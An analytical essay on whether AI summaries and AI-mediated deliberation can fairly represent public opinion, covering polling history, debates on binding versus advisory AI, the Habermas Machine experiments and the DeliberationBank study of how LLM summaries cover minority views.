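### What pollsters promised

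George Gallup made much the same argument for opinion polls. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006) recounts how Gallup and two rivals correctly forecast Franklin Roosevelt's victory in the 1936 presidential election. Their samples were a small fraction of the size of those used by the *Literary Digest*, a magazine whose postal surveys had correctly predicted the previous five elections but got this one wrong. By 1940 an estimated 8 million people received Gallup's reports. He promised that polls would "enable the American people to speak for themselves" and would weaken political machines and pressure groups, which he called "minorities representing themselves as the majority". His competitor Elmo Roper thought polls were more democratic than elections because they reached people who never voted.

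Igo finds that practice fell short of these promises, partly because of money. Newspapers, broadcasters and other companies paid for the polls, and pollsters did not always adopt better methods when these became available. The pollsters' assumptions about women, workers, immigrants and African Americans also affected whom they looked for and how they portrayed "the public". The polls portrayed a public more united and harmonious than the real one could have been.

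Manin objects that even with a perfect sample, the polling organization and its client choose the questions and the possible answers. Voters in an election also choose from a list, but anyone may try to get on it. Still, Manin disagrees with critics who dismiss polls as manipulation, because a few organizers usually start demonstrations and petitions too, and then ask other people to join. He writes that polls deserve "neither so much credit nor so much blame". To him, they are one more partial expression of opinion that a sensible government will consider, but apart from outright revolt, only a vote is binding.

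This criticism applies only partly to AI summaries, because people who answer in their own words can complain about traffic when the ministry has asked about stoves. But the ministry still chooses the topic and writes the instructions for the LLM, so the summary can leave that complaint out.

Manin also observes that public opinion has force partly because citizens find out what other citizens think. Someone who discovers that thousands share her view becomes more confident and has people to organize with. Dictators understand this, and some communist governments ran opinion polls, even with advice from Western experts, but never published the results. If a ministry keeps an AI summary to itself, officials likewise learn what the public thinks, but citizens don't learn what others think. Publishing the summary would give people a chance to act on it or dispute it.

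### Guiding a decision without binding it

Revel and Pénigaud would let AI accounts of public opinion influence political decisions, by informing debate and putting pressure on politicians, but never bind those decisions. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a supercomputer called Multivac interviews one voter and then decides who will run the country. Revel and Pénigaud would refuse to let Multivac decide, even if it were extremely good at this.

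One of Revel and Pénigaud's reasons is that people can't give informed consent to rules they don't understand. Counting votes is crude, but every voter can see how ballots count and knows that everybody else can too. Nobody can follow how an LLM weighs 100,000 letters, and citizens couldn't confirm that it had treated them equally. Revel and Pénigaud worry most about deference. We can withdraw our trust from a politician, but if people believed that a machine was wiser than all of them, they would think nobody was qualified to overrule it.

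The point about understanding is the weakest of these. A system can publish its rule for combining preferences, and few citizens know how a parliamentary committee arrives at its text. But unlike the model, the committee's members have to stand for election.

Revel and Pénigaud also draw on Manin to argue that the people are protected by the gap that always exists between what they want and what their representatives do. I find this more persuasive than any claim about black boxes. A government that could claim to embody the public will perfectly could tell its opponents that they were resisting their own wishes. On this view, a supposed perfect match is more dangerous than an obvious mismatch, which people can at least complain about.

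Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, draw a similar boundary. They examine proposals to have LLMs summarize opinions, aggregate them and predict how voters would choose, and ask whether these serve democratic values. Some parts of democracy, they argue, are valuable in themselves and not only for their results, so automating them destroys that value. And where people have unequal power and disagree deeply, they need procedures that are fair and that everyone can see are fair. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep LLMs out of formal decision-making and use them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. For instance, a residents' association might use an LLM to find the pages that affect its street in a huge planning file. If the LLM got something wrong, somebody would have time to notice before a decision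 was made.

An official consultation is hard to place in this division, because the ministry runs it as a step towards a decision but the consultation itself decides nothing. Read strictly, the rule would forbid the ministry to use an AI summary of the letters it receives but allow a newspaper to publish one, even if the ministry had checked its summary more carefully. It seems better to ask how the summary is used. If a minister reads it along with other material before making a decision she must defend, it is close to ordinary public debate. If she has to follow it, or sees nothing else, it has become part of the decision.

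Supporters of mass deliberation think caution also has drawbacks. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that democracies now offer serious discussion to a few people and superficial participation to everyone else. AI could prompt people to reflect, summarize and group their contributions, and moderate their discussions. Each additional participant would add little to the cost, and the price of running a model of a given quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year. Algorithms would still shape debate without these systems, because much political argument already takes place on social media platforms whose owners design them to hold people's attention.

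This argument strongly supports using AI, but not obeying it. Enríquez and his co-authors adopt Lazar and Manuali's rule and add a restriction of their own. They approve of software that finds agreement among statements people have written, but fear that software that generates the agreed statement may replace deliberation. By that standard, an AI-written consensus statement is suspect even when it is only advisory. I doubt the distinction is so clear in practice, since an AI summary of thousands of contributions is also machine-written text. Enríquez and his co-authors also acknowledge that the evidence so far shows parts of such systems working in carefully designed settings, not reliably everywhere.

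Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, writing in AI Frontiers, challenge the rule against binding more directly. They argue that politicians learn very little from elections about what voters want, and that a popular proposal can fail at a referendum because its wording is slightly off. A personal AI proxy could answer hundreds of detailed questions for its owner and consult her when it was unsure. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote in a single legislature. Poorer citizens vote less often than richer ones, so giving everyone a proxy might make politics more equal. Schneier and Sanders note that people already leave most decisions to institutions they barely understand, so the idea may be less alien than it sounds.

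I think proxy voting is the best argument for binding authority, because it replaces the summary with a count. Each person has one vote, everybody can check the total, and the only hidden part is each proxy's guess about what its owner wants. If the owner authorized the proxy and could correct it in time, its vote should arguably bind like any other. The best objection comes from Schneier and Sanders themselves, who argue that people form political opinions through education, discussion and debate. People who leave this to a proxy may lose the ability to form their own opinions, and may start to believe the machine's version of what they want. Their power to correct the proxy would then be of little use. Schneier and Sanders call proxy voting far more speculative than proxies that advise, and for now they want AI to help citizens take part.

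### How advice becomes authority

A text with no formal authority may still come to bind people in practice. Suppose the ministry marks its AI summary of the stove consultation "advisory", but the minister quotes its finding in parliament that 62 of 100 respondents support a ban in some form. Newspapers repeat the figure, and people soon treat it as the view of the whole public. There is historical evidence for this step, though it concerns polls. Igo shows that pollsters' figures spread through newspaper columns and radio programmes within a few years, and over several decades became closely connected with how Americans understood the national public.

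Next, the figure becomes the default. Officials drafting the bill start from 62 because it is already in the file, and later meetings start from their draft. This is conjecture, but it is plausible given how offices work.

The burden of proof then shifts to anyone who doubts the ministry's figure. A member of parliament who suspects that some of the 62 wanted an exemption has to disprove the figure, though nobody has asked the ministry to prove it, and she needs the letters and time to read them. This shift is also conjecture. *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers's critique of the Habermas Machine, quotes the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who warns that people who regard AI-written statements as unusually neutral may examine them less critically. His warning gives one reason to expect the shift, but it is a prediction too.

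Finally, officials may stop reading the letters. They will read fewer of them, since a ministry buys such a tool to save officials from reading everything. It is less certain that they will stop reading even a sample. Revel and Pénigaud cite research on people's tendency to rely too much on AI systems, which gives the idea some general support, but they argue for their own warning about AI accounts of public opinion and don't test it experimentally. If officials do stop reading even a sample, nobody in the ministry will be able to tell the member of parliament whether she is right.

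Revel and Pénigaud also fear that a leader will decide first and then use an AI account of public opinion to justify the decision. The account would then appear to have authority even though it had no influence on the decision.

Interrupting the process would take little work. The official who signs the summary could read 200 letters drawn at random from the 100,000. If 2% of the letters made a particular complaint, she would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. She could then answer the member of parliament from her own reading.

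### Human summarizers have this power too

Ministries have long trusted civil servants to decide which letters a minister hears about, even though civil servants have political opinions, get tired, and leave things out. An LLM might do this work better, but Lazar and Manuali give three reasons to treat it differently: people can hold human summarizers to account, the biases of many different humans partly cancel out, and an LLM operates on a far larger scale.

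A clerk who routinely skips badly spelled letters harms the people who write to one office, but if every department uses a model that does the same, those people are harmed whichever department they write to.

Averaging summaries cancels out less of their error when the errors are correlated. Suppose 20 summarizers each estimate support for a policy, and each is typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the summarizers all rely on the same model, the average is typically off by 10 × √(0.8 + 0.2/20), or 9 points, which is hardly better than a single summary. These numbers are invented, and human officials who went to the same universities will not make independent errors either, but we should expect errors to be more correlated when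 all the summaries rely on a single model.

Using models from several companies may not solve the problem. Wichers reports a study by Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall of AI voting advice before Japan's 2026 lower-house election. Five major chatbots consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party to simulated left-leaning voters, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The chatbots had free access to the party's website and newspaper, while most major Japanese news organizations had blocked the software that collects text for AI systems. The study concerns voting advice, not summaries of voters' letters, but it shows how rival systems can make the same error because they rely on the same sources.

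The authorship of an AI account is also less clear, as in the stove report. If a civil servant misreports a consultation, a parliamentary committee can summon her, ask why, and expect her next report to follow the principles she has just defended. Revel and Pénigaud argue that an LLM cannot be answerable in this way, because it has no settled character that anyone could hold it to.

A government may not fully control the AI summarizer it uses. Wichers gives the example of Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot took more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions before one election. The party later released part of the code, which contained a list of blocked terms that limited the chatbot's replies on some issues. It is unclear whether the party knew about the particular blocked words. The chatbot ran on Claude, a model with limits set by its developer,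 Anthropic. Similarly, a ministry that buys a summarizer may get restrictions from the vendor and the model's developer in addition to its own instructions. Gallup's clients, who also had influence over his polls, could read the questionnaire, but a ministry may not be able to see all of these restrictions.

An AI system is easier to supervise than a clerk in one respect, because it can read the same letters again as though for the first time and a clerk cannot. A ministry can give it the letters twice with different instructions and compare the results. The ministry can also add letters whose contents it already knows and check whether they appear in the summary.

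## Experiments with live groups: the Habermas Machine

A consensus statement is easier to test than most AI accounts of public opinion, because the people it describes can read it and say whether they agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested such statements with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

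### How the machine writes a statement

Human mediators sometimes "caucus", which means that they meet each party in private and then propose something everyone might accept. The Habermas Machine does the same, so the members of a group never talk to each other. One question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
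2. An LLM uses the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots and holds an election, which one candidate wins. It repeats the process to get several winners.
5. The members rank the winners themselves, and another election picks the group's initial statement.
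6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), members rank four drafts, so in each round a group sees and votes on only four of the 64 candidates.

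Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. Tessler and colleagues trained them on data from 2,473 people who had discussed 1,630 questions. The writing model learned from statements these people rated highly, and the ranking model from how they ranked the statements. The ranking model gives each statement a score for each member. If statements A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the member prefers A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is 73%.

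In their 2026 article on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election, in which the machine predicts how each person would vote, did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed. They warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Those people would then lose influence before seeing any drafts. As one remedy, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the predictions and letting them correct any mistakes.

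The simulated and real elections both use the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other candidate wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories from one candidate to another, rating each chain by its weakest victory, and the candidate with the strongest chains wins. Tessler and colleagues chose this method because near-identical candidates do not split the vote, and an LLM writes many near-identical candidates.

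The drawback is that a bare majority can get its way completely. In the earlier example of seven people ranking options for wood-burning stoves, the Schulze method would choose the full ban because four of the seven prefer it to each alternative, even though the other three put it last.

### Machine drafts against human drafts

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement that their group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and people tend to rate longer statements higher. But the machine's statements still received stronger endorsement after a statistical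 adjustment for length.

The machine's advantage was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. They also had no critique round, whereas a professional would normally show people a draft, listen to their objections and change it. A government therefore can't use this comparison to decide whether to replace professional mediators. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine needed seconds and the humans needed several minutes. The result is also less firm than the headline figure of 5,734 participants makes it look, because only 439 people took part in the comparison and more than two-fifths of the total supplied training data.

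The critiques made a clearer difference. In the three main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had put more work into it. To rule that out, Tessler and colleagues had 50 new groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups preferred the statements from that version. Of all the results, this comes closest to showing responsiveness in Pitkin's sense, because people objected to a text and it changed in a way they liked.

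### Whether groups moved closer together

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues defined group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

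An average rise of eight points is equivalent to only one person changing sides in every five discussions. When a group of five goes from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split, its score rises by 40 points, from 20 to 60.

Another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statement, and their agreement did not change, so learning what other people think is apparently not enough. However, these groups also skipped the critique round, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the machine's text from that of spending longer on the question. An exploratory result suggests that the critiques were not essential. Groups with a human mediator also wrote no critiques, yet they converged to a similar degree on the questions where the human's statement beat the machine's. If that result holds up, the convergence came from mediation, in which somebody offers the group a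 common text, and not from AI in particular.

The participants' own reports are harder to interpret. After 60% of discussions they said their view had not changed, and after 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet two-thirds of the time they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. The machine may have put into words what they already thought, or they may have found it easier to adopt a well-written paragraph than to defend their own. A survey question can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would do much to reassure someone worried about AI speaking for people.

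### What happened to minorities

A statement could win approval from most members by leaving out the views of the rest. Tessler and colleagues checked for this in the discussions that began with a disagreement, which were about 77% of those in the main experiments. The minority here means the members who held the less popular position in their group, on average 29% of the group.

The researchers measured influence with a text embedding, which converts a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they embedded one sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, then placed every opinion and group statement along the line between the two. They then found the mixture of majority and minority opinions that best reproduced the group statement's position. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements,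 which matches the minority's share of the group's members, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

To see how much this matters, put the majority's position at +1 and the minority's at −1. A statement that gives the minority a weight of *w* then sits at (1 − *w*) − *w*, or 1 − 2*w*:

- initial statements: 1 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.42
- revised statements: 1 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.28

The critiques moved the average statement a third of the way towards the midpoint between the two sides, but left it on the majority's side. Tessler and colleagues describe the revised statements as overweighting the minority, which is correct if each side's influence should match its numbers. But someone who expects common ground to lie at the midpoint would say the statements still favoured the majority.

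Members' opinions tended to move towards the majority. Across the three main experiments, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Random changes of mind would produce the opposite pattern, because a majority has more members to lose. Something was therefore drawing people towards the larger side, even as the text moved towards the smaller one. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority. Noticing that they were outnumbered doesn't seem to explain the shift either, because people in groups that only read each other's opinions could notice this too, and those groups didn't converge.

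A panel of 155 outside raters also compared the machine's statements with the human mediators'. They rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective, but no more likely to include the minority's view. That experiment had no critique round, so the raters judged first drafts. Their ratings neither contradict nor confirm the higher weight that the revised statements gave to minority views.

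The embedding measure also has limits. Positions on the line correlate at 0.64 with people's ratings, so they account for only about 41% of the variation in those ratings. A single line can represent only one kind of disagreement. The eight traffic objectors in the stove consultation would probably land near the middle, and so could a statement that doesn't mention traffic. A minority's weight can rise because the text softens the majority's conclusion, even if it leaves out every reason the minority gave, so the measure can't be used to judge whether a statement covers those reasons. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ways of framing a question that go beyond a mixture of the original opinions.

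Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether the machine got its agreement by writing vague statements. They used roughly 70 of its statements on each of eight topics. For each statement, they think up borderline cases and ask a varied panel whether the statement would permit each one. If a proportion *x* of the panel says yes, the case scores 4*x*(1 − *x*), so an even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores 0.36, and unanimity scores 0. The statement's ambiguity is the average score over all its cases.

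The vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of "disagree" ratings hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have weakened support without reducing opposition. This is reassuring, but it is provisional because the panel consisted of AI personas. In a separate test on university speech rules, their scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those of human raters.

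Chooi and colleagues point out that the minority weights are averages, so they guarantee nothing to the minority in any particular group. The researchers propose a rule called the proportional veto core, which gives minorities veto power in proportion to their size. For example, 3/7 of the voters can block an option if they all prefer more than 4/7 of the options to it. In the stove example, the three people who put the full ban last can block it because they prefer the other two options, which make up 2/3 of the total. Six of the seven people can block having no ban under the same rule, which leaves only the ban with an exemption.

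This looks like a better rule for a text that claims to express common ground. The Schulze method lets even a slim majority choose a statement that insults the minority, if one of the candidates does so. But Chooi and colleagues tested their rule only on preferences that ChatGPT made up for imaginary people, so nobody yet knows whether real groups would be happier with the results. A veto also depends on which statements are available, so whoever controls the model that writes them would still have considerable power.

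### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants came from an online platform for paid research, so Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a more representative group. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who together matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status and region. They considered nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. They heard no expert evidence, although members of citizens' assemblies normally do.

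Group agreement rose about as much as before. Opinion also moved in a consistent direction across the groups on five of the nine questions:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
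| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but this could easily be chance.

Based on the asylum result, a government could truthfully announce that a representative group of citizens had become more favorable to easier asylum after deliberating, and that a majority now supported it. But because every group in the assembly used the machine, there is no way to tell whether the same 200 people would have moved as far after an ordinary conversation or an hour of thinking alone. The statistical evidence is strong for prisons and asylum but weaker for the other three proposals, which passed only the usual 5% threshold. With nine independent questions, the chance that at least one would pass that threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

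The model may also have pushed every group the same way. Because a single system wrote for all of them, a slight slant in its statements could have moved many groups in parallel and looked like independent agreement. Tessler and colleagues tested for this and found no reliable link between how far a group's statements leaned towards a proposal and how many of its members came to support it. This counts against a large effect, but the test could have missed a small one because it relies on the same embedding measure, and errors in a measure make real links harder to detect.

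### Agreement without conversation

The Habermas Machine has drawn much criticism from political theorists, partly because of its name. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine makes agreement compulsory. People who discuss a question honestly may find that their positions are irreconcilable, which can be useful to learn, but with the machine, this would have to count as a failure. On this reading, Habermas asked only that people be open to agreement when they argue, and even described consensus as "unattainable".

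In the 2025 article *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe also questions what kind of agreement a generator of consensus can produce. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) interprets Volpe as arguing that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other. Zaghouani proposes that every draft include a line naming the conflicts that remain, and that participants be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them.

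Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement does not have to express a single view, since members may endorse it as a fair record of where they differ. In their 2026 article, they define common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe it. A statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another would qualify. They also say that the machine's output is a proposal that people can reject.

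The reply answers the claim that the machine treats its result as final, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about compulsory agreement. The ranking model favours drafts that members are likely to agree with, and the procedure always produces a winner, even if everybody dislikes all four drafts. It would help to make two small changes, adding the option "we have no common statement" to the ballot and publishing the members' ratings with the text.

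Palomo Hernández makes two further criticisms that have less force. The first is that the machine maximizes average satisfaction, as a utilitarian would. This is true of a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted levels of agreement, but the later version uses rankings instead. The second is that an AI system and its designers set the agenda. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, in which an LLM wrote 10,000 questions from 175 examples and the researchers kept about 5,500 after removing those likely to provoke offence. But a ministry could avoid the problem by letting groups choose their own questions, which Palomo Hernández accepts is possible.

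The more serious complaint is that participants don't talk to each other. Palomo Hernández argues that people who write opinions and rank drafts alone are supplying the machine with material and are not deliberating. Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a similar point in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, where he imagines people isolated in pods who make policy by communicating only with the machine. He thinks the most meaningful democratic work happens in the friction between people. He also notes the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust, respect or understand each other any better.

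Tessler and colleagues defend private input because it protects people from social pressure. Someone with an unpopular opinion can state it anonymously, and nobody can dominate by talking the most. In the 2026 article they concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent. They report that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. But these answers concern the process and the issue, while Sætra asked about people's attitudes to one another.

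How much this matters depends on what the statement is for. A residents' association that wants an acceptable paragraph about parking can probably manage without empathy. After a bitter dispute, people may need to trust each other before any agreed text will last. Tessler and colleagues make a similar point about putting policies into practice, and leave open whether a proposal reached through AI mediation will last without that trust.

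### Trials that put people back in contact

Two newer experiments use AI in ways that give other people a larger role. For *AI and Collective Decisions*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an AI interviewer that asks people about their personal experience of a policy. A visual display shows these experiences next to the predicted support for the policy. In a randomized experiment with 181 people, those who used the display rated legitimacy, trust and understanding of others' perspectives higher, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their own preferences. The experiment was small and measured perceived legitimacy, but it suggests that people who lose may accept a result more readily once they know something about those who won.

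Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested part of the AI Reflector that Revel and Pénigaud proposed. Revel is also one of the paper's senior authors. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, without a chatbot, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The members of each group then discussed the policy by text, without AI.

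Li and colleagues scored the discussions on an index of behaviors such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. The gain over unassisted writing was 0.27 standard deviations, and the improvement came from groups whose members disagreed. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for people on the other side.

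The LLM that rated the discussion messages was the same model that had guided the participants' reflection, so it may have favoured habits of expression that people had picked up from it. Li and colleagues compared its ratings with those of another model and with human checks on 108 messages, and found them reliable. Among participants who used the chatbot, changes of mind came after the private reflection, whereas in the other groups they came after the discussion. Even a neutral chatbot may therefore take over some of the persuading that citizens would otherwise do to each other.

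Neither experiment repeats the original one, and an independent replication of the Habermas Machine is hard to find. Palomo Hernández noted in October 2025 that only the design team had tested it. Michiel Bakker, one of the 2024 study's two lead authors, also co-authored both the ambiguity analysis and the chatbot experiment. The data are public, so outsiders can check the calculations, but an independent replication would need new groups and different organizers.

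### From five people to a country

James Fishkin argues that democracies face a trilemma between political equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation. A national vote provides the first two but little deliberation. Online forums can offer participation and debate, but organized interests may dominate them. Deliberative polls provide equality and deliberation but include only a few people. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues ask whether AI mediation could ease the trilemma, since an LLM can now process thousands of opinions at once.

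The experiments can't show how well the method would work at a larger scale, because the groups had about five members. A person in a group that small can read every opinion and see whether the statement is fair, which would be hard with 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues point out that a statement on that scale might draw on opinions the model had invented. They also fear that optimizing for the approval of a large and varied group could produce short, bland text.

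Their most concrete suggestion is to work upwards from small groups. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary.

However, the seating plan would matter a great deal. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share an unusual concern. If the organizers spread them evenly, there is one at each table, and the concern might drop out of all 100 statements in the first round. If they sit together, they fill ten tables and write ten of the statements. Both plans are defensible, but they could lead to different accounts of what the residents want. The organizers would need to choose a plan in advance and publish it.

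No decision depended on any of the statements in these experiments, so participants had little reason to be dishonest. If a statement could stop a housing development, opponents might exaggerate their views or coordinate what they wrote to shift the text toward their position. Counting rankings instead of strength of feeling gives some protection, because nobody can give their first choice extra weight. But the model also uses the written opinions to draft the statements, and exaggeration could influence those drafts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine depends on participants being sincere, and that people who use it repeatedly may learn how to manipulate it. They call for adversarial testing to find out how much damage this could do.

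## Tests of AI summaries: which opinions get left out

Members of a Habermas Machine group could object to a draft, but most people who answer a government consultation cannot, so someone else has to notice if their opinion is missing. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well LLM summaries cover the opinions they are based on, and whether they cover minority opinions less well than common ones.

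### The DeliberationBank study

The researchers chose ten questions. Five asked people to take a side, for instance on whether the US government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as "How has AI changed your life?" For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, which made 3,000 in all. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions, and six people read each summary. These readers first wrote down their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) on four dimensions:

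- *Representativeness*: whether it reflects the reader's own perspective, which makes this a rating of coverage
- *Informativeness*: how much useful information it gives
- *Neutrality*: whether it is balanced
- *Policy approval*: whether the reader would want policymakers to use it

The 3,000 opinions and 4,500 sets of ratings make up a dataset called DeliberationBank. The readers were new recruits, so the LLMs had never seen their opinions. A low rating for representativeness could therefore mean either that the LLM had left out the reader's opinion or that nobody in its sample had expressed it.

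The researchers used the ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then had 18 LLMs summarize 10 to 300 opinions at a time, and used DeliberationJudge to score each summary against every opinion in the input.

Averaged over the four dimensions, scores ranged from 0.55 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 0.62 for GPT-5-Mini. The scale goes from 0 to 1, but the researchers constructed it so that a score of *s* corresponds to a rating of 8*s* − 1. The worst model averaged about 3.4 out of 5 and the best about 4.0, or "slightly good" on the rating form.

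Scores rose until the input reached about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that LLMs fail to make use of larger collections. A more favorable interpretation is that a summary of 300 opinions serves each person about as well as a summary of 100, because the score is an average over everyone in the input. The largest input in the study was 1,000 opinions, so the results provide little evidence about how well LLMs would summarize 100,000 letters to a ministry.

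The study found no consistent link between a comment's position in the input and how well the summary covered it. The researchers gave two models 500 and then 1,000 comments on each of two questions, and concluded that position is not a major source of bias. The study's introduction lists order bias among the problems it identified, but the results contradict this, so the study is not evidence that position is a major source of bias.

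### Two definitions of a minority

To examine minority opinions more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways.

The first definition counted respondents as the minority if they answered "yes" when the survey asked whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Everyone else, including those who were unsure, counted as the majority.

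The second definition was statistical. The researchers converted each opinion into an embedding, so that similar opinions lay close together, and looked for opinions with few others nearby. Their measure, the local outlier factor, compares the density of opinions around a given opinion with the density around its 20 nearest neighbours. A score of 2 means that the neighbours' surroundings are about twice as dense. They calculated scores separately for supporters, opponents and neutral respondents on tariffs, and within each of eight topic clusters on AI. They counted the highest-scoring 10% of opinions in each group as the minority.

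Both minorities got lower representativeness scores than everyone else:

| Group | Question | Gap in score | Gap on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who think they differ from most | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| People who think they differ from most | AI | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
| Statistically unusual opinions | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Statistically unusual opinions | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
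| Randomly chosen opinions | Both | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The last row is a control. The researchers drew random groups of the same relative size as the statistical minority and found almost no gap, so group size alone doesn't explain the gaps in the other rows.

The two definitions mostly pick out different people. One respondent used AI to help ferment kombucha, which is statistically unusual, but did not feel part of a minority. Another felt out of step but had only written that it was too early to judge the tariffs, as many others had. Fewer than 10% of the people who met either definition met both, and even that overlap may be little more than coincidence. The study reports a 1.8% overlap on tariffs. If that is a share of all 1,000 respondents, 18 people met both definitions. The other published figures imply that about 110 people met the first and 108 the second, and two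 unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 12 people (1,000 × 0.11 × 0.108).

Neither definition quite captures a minority view in the ordinary sense of an opinion that a small share of participants hold. Suppose 80 of 1,000 people answering the stove consultation complain about traffic in similar words. Their letters would form a crowded cluster, so the statistical method would probably not flag them, and they might well believe that most people agree with them. A minister should still hear about such a group.

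### How much the gaps matter

An average gap of 0.04, or 0.32 points out of 5, could describe two very different outcomes. About one in three people with unusual opinions could rate the summary one point lower than other people do. Or 8 in 100 could give it the lowest rating instead of the highest, while the other 92 rate it no lower. The second outcome is much worse in a consultation, because the summary has practically left those eight people out.

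The gaps also depend on the judge. The researchers first gave ordinary LLMs the same rating task as the human readers, but the LLMs' ratings never correlated with people's at more than 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. DeliberationJudge reached about 0.48, which still accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. On two topics that were not in its training data, school phone bans and flexible work, its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23, so a ministry could not simply apply it to a consultation on another new topic, such as stoves.

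Some of this disagreement may come from the readers, since two people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently. The study cannot show how much, because only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary. However, random errors would mostly cancel out over 1,000 opinions.

A systematic error would not cancel out. If DeliberationJudge gives low scores to any oddly worded opinion, whatever the summary contains, it will find a minority gap in every model. The gap was indeed very similar across models. When the researchers applied the statistical definition to all ten questions, the gap averaged 0.036, and all 18 models, from the tiny Qwen model to GPT-5, fell between 0.031 and 0.040. The random control does not rule out this explanation, but the researchers could test it by writing a summary that explicitly includes the unusual opinions and checking whether the gap closes.

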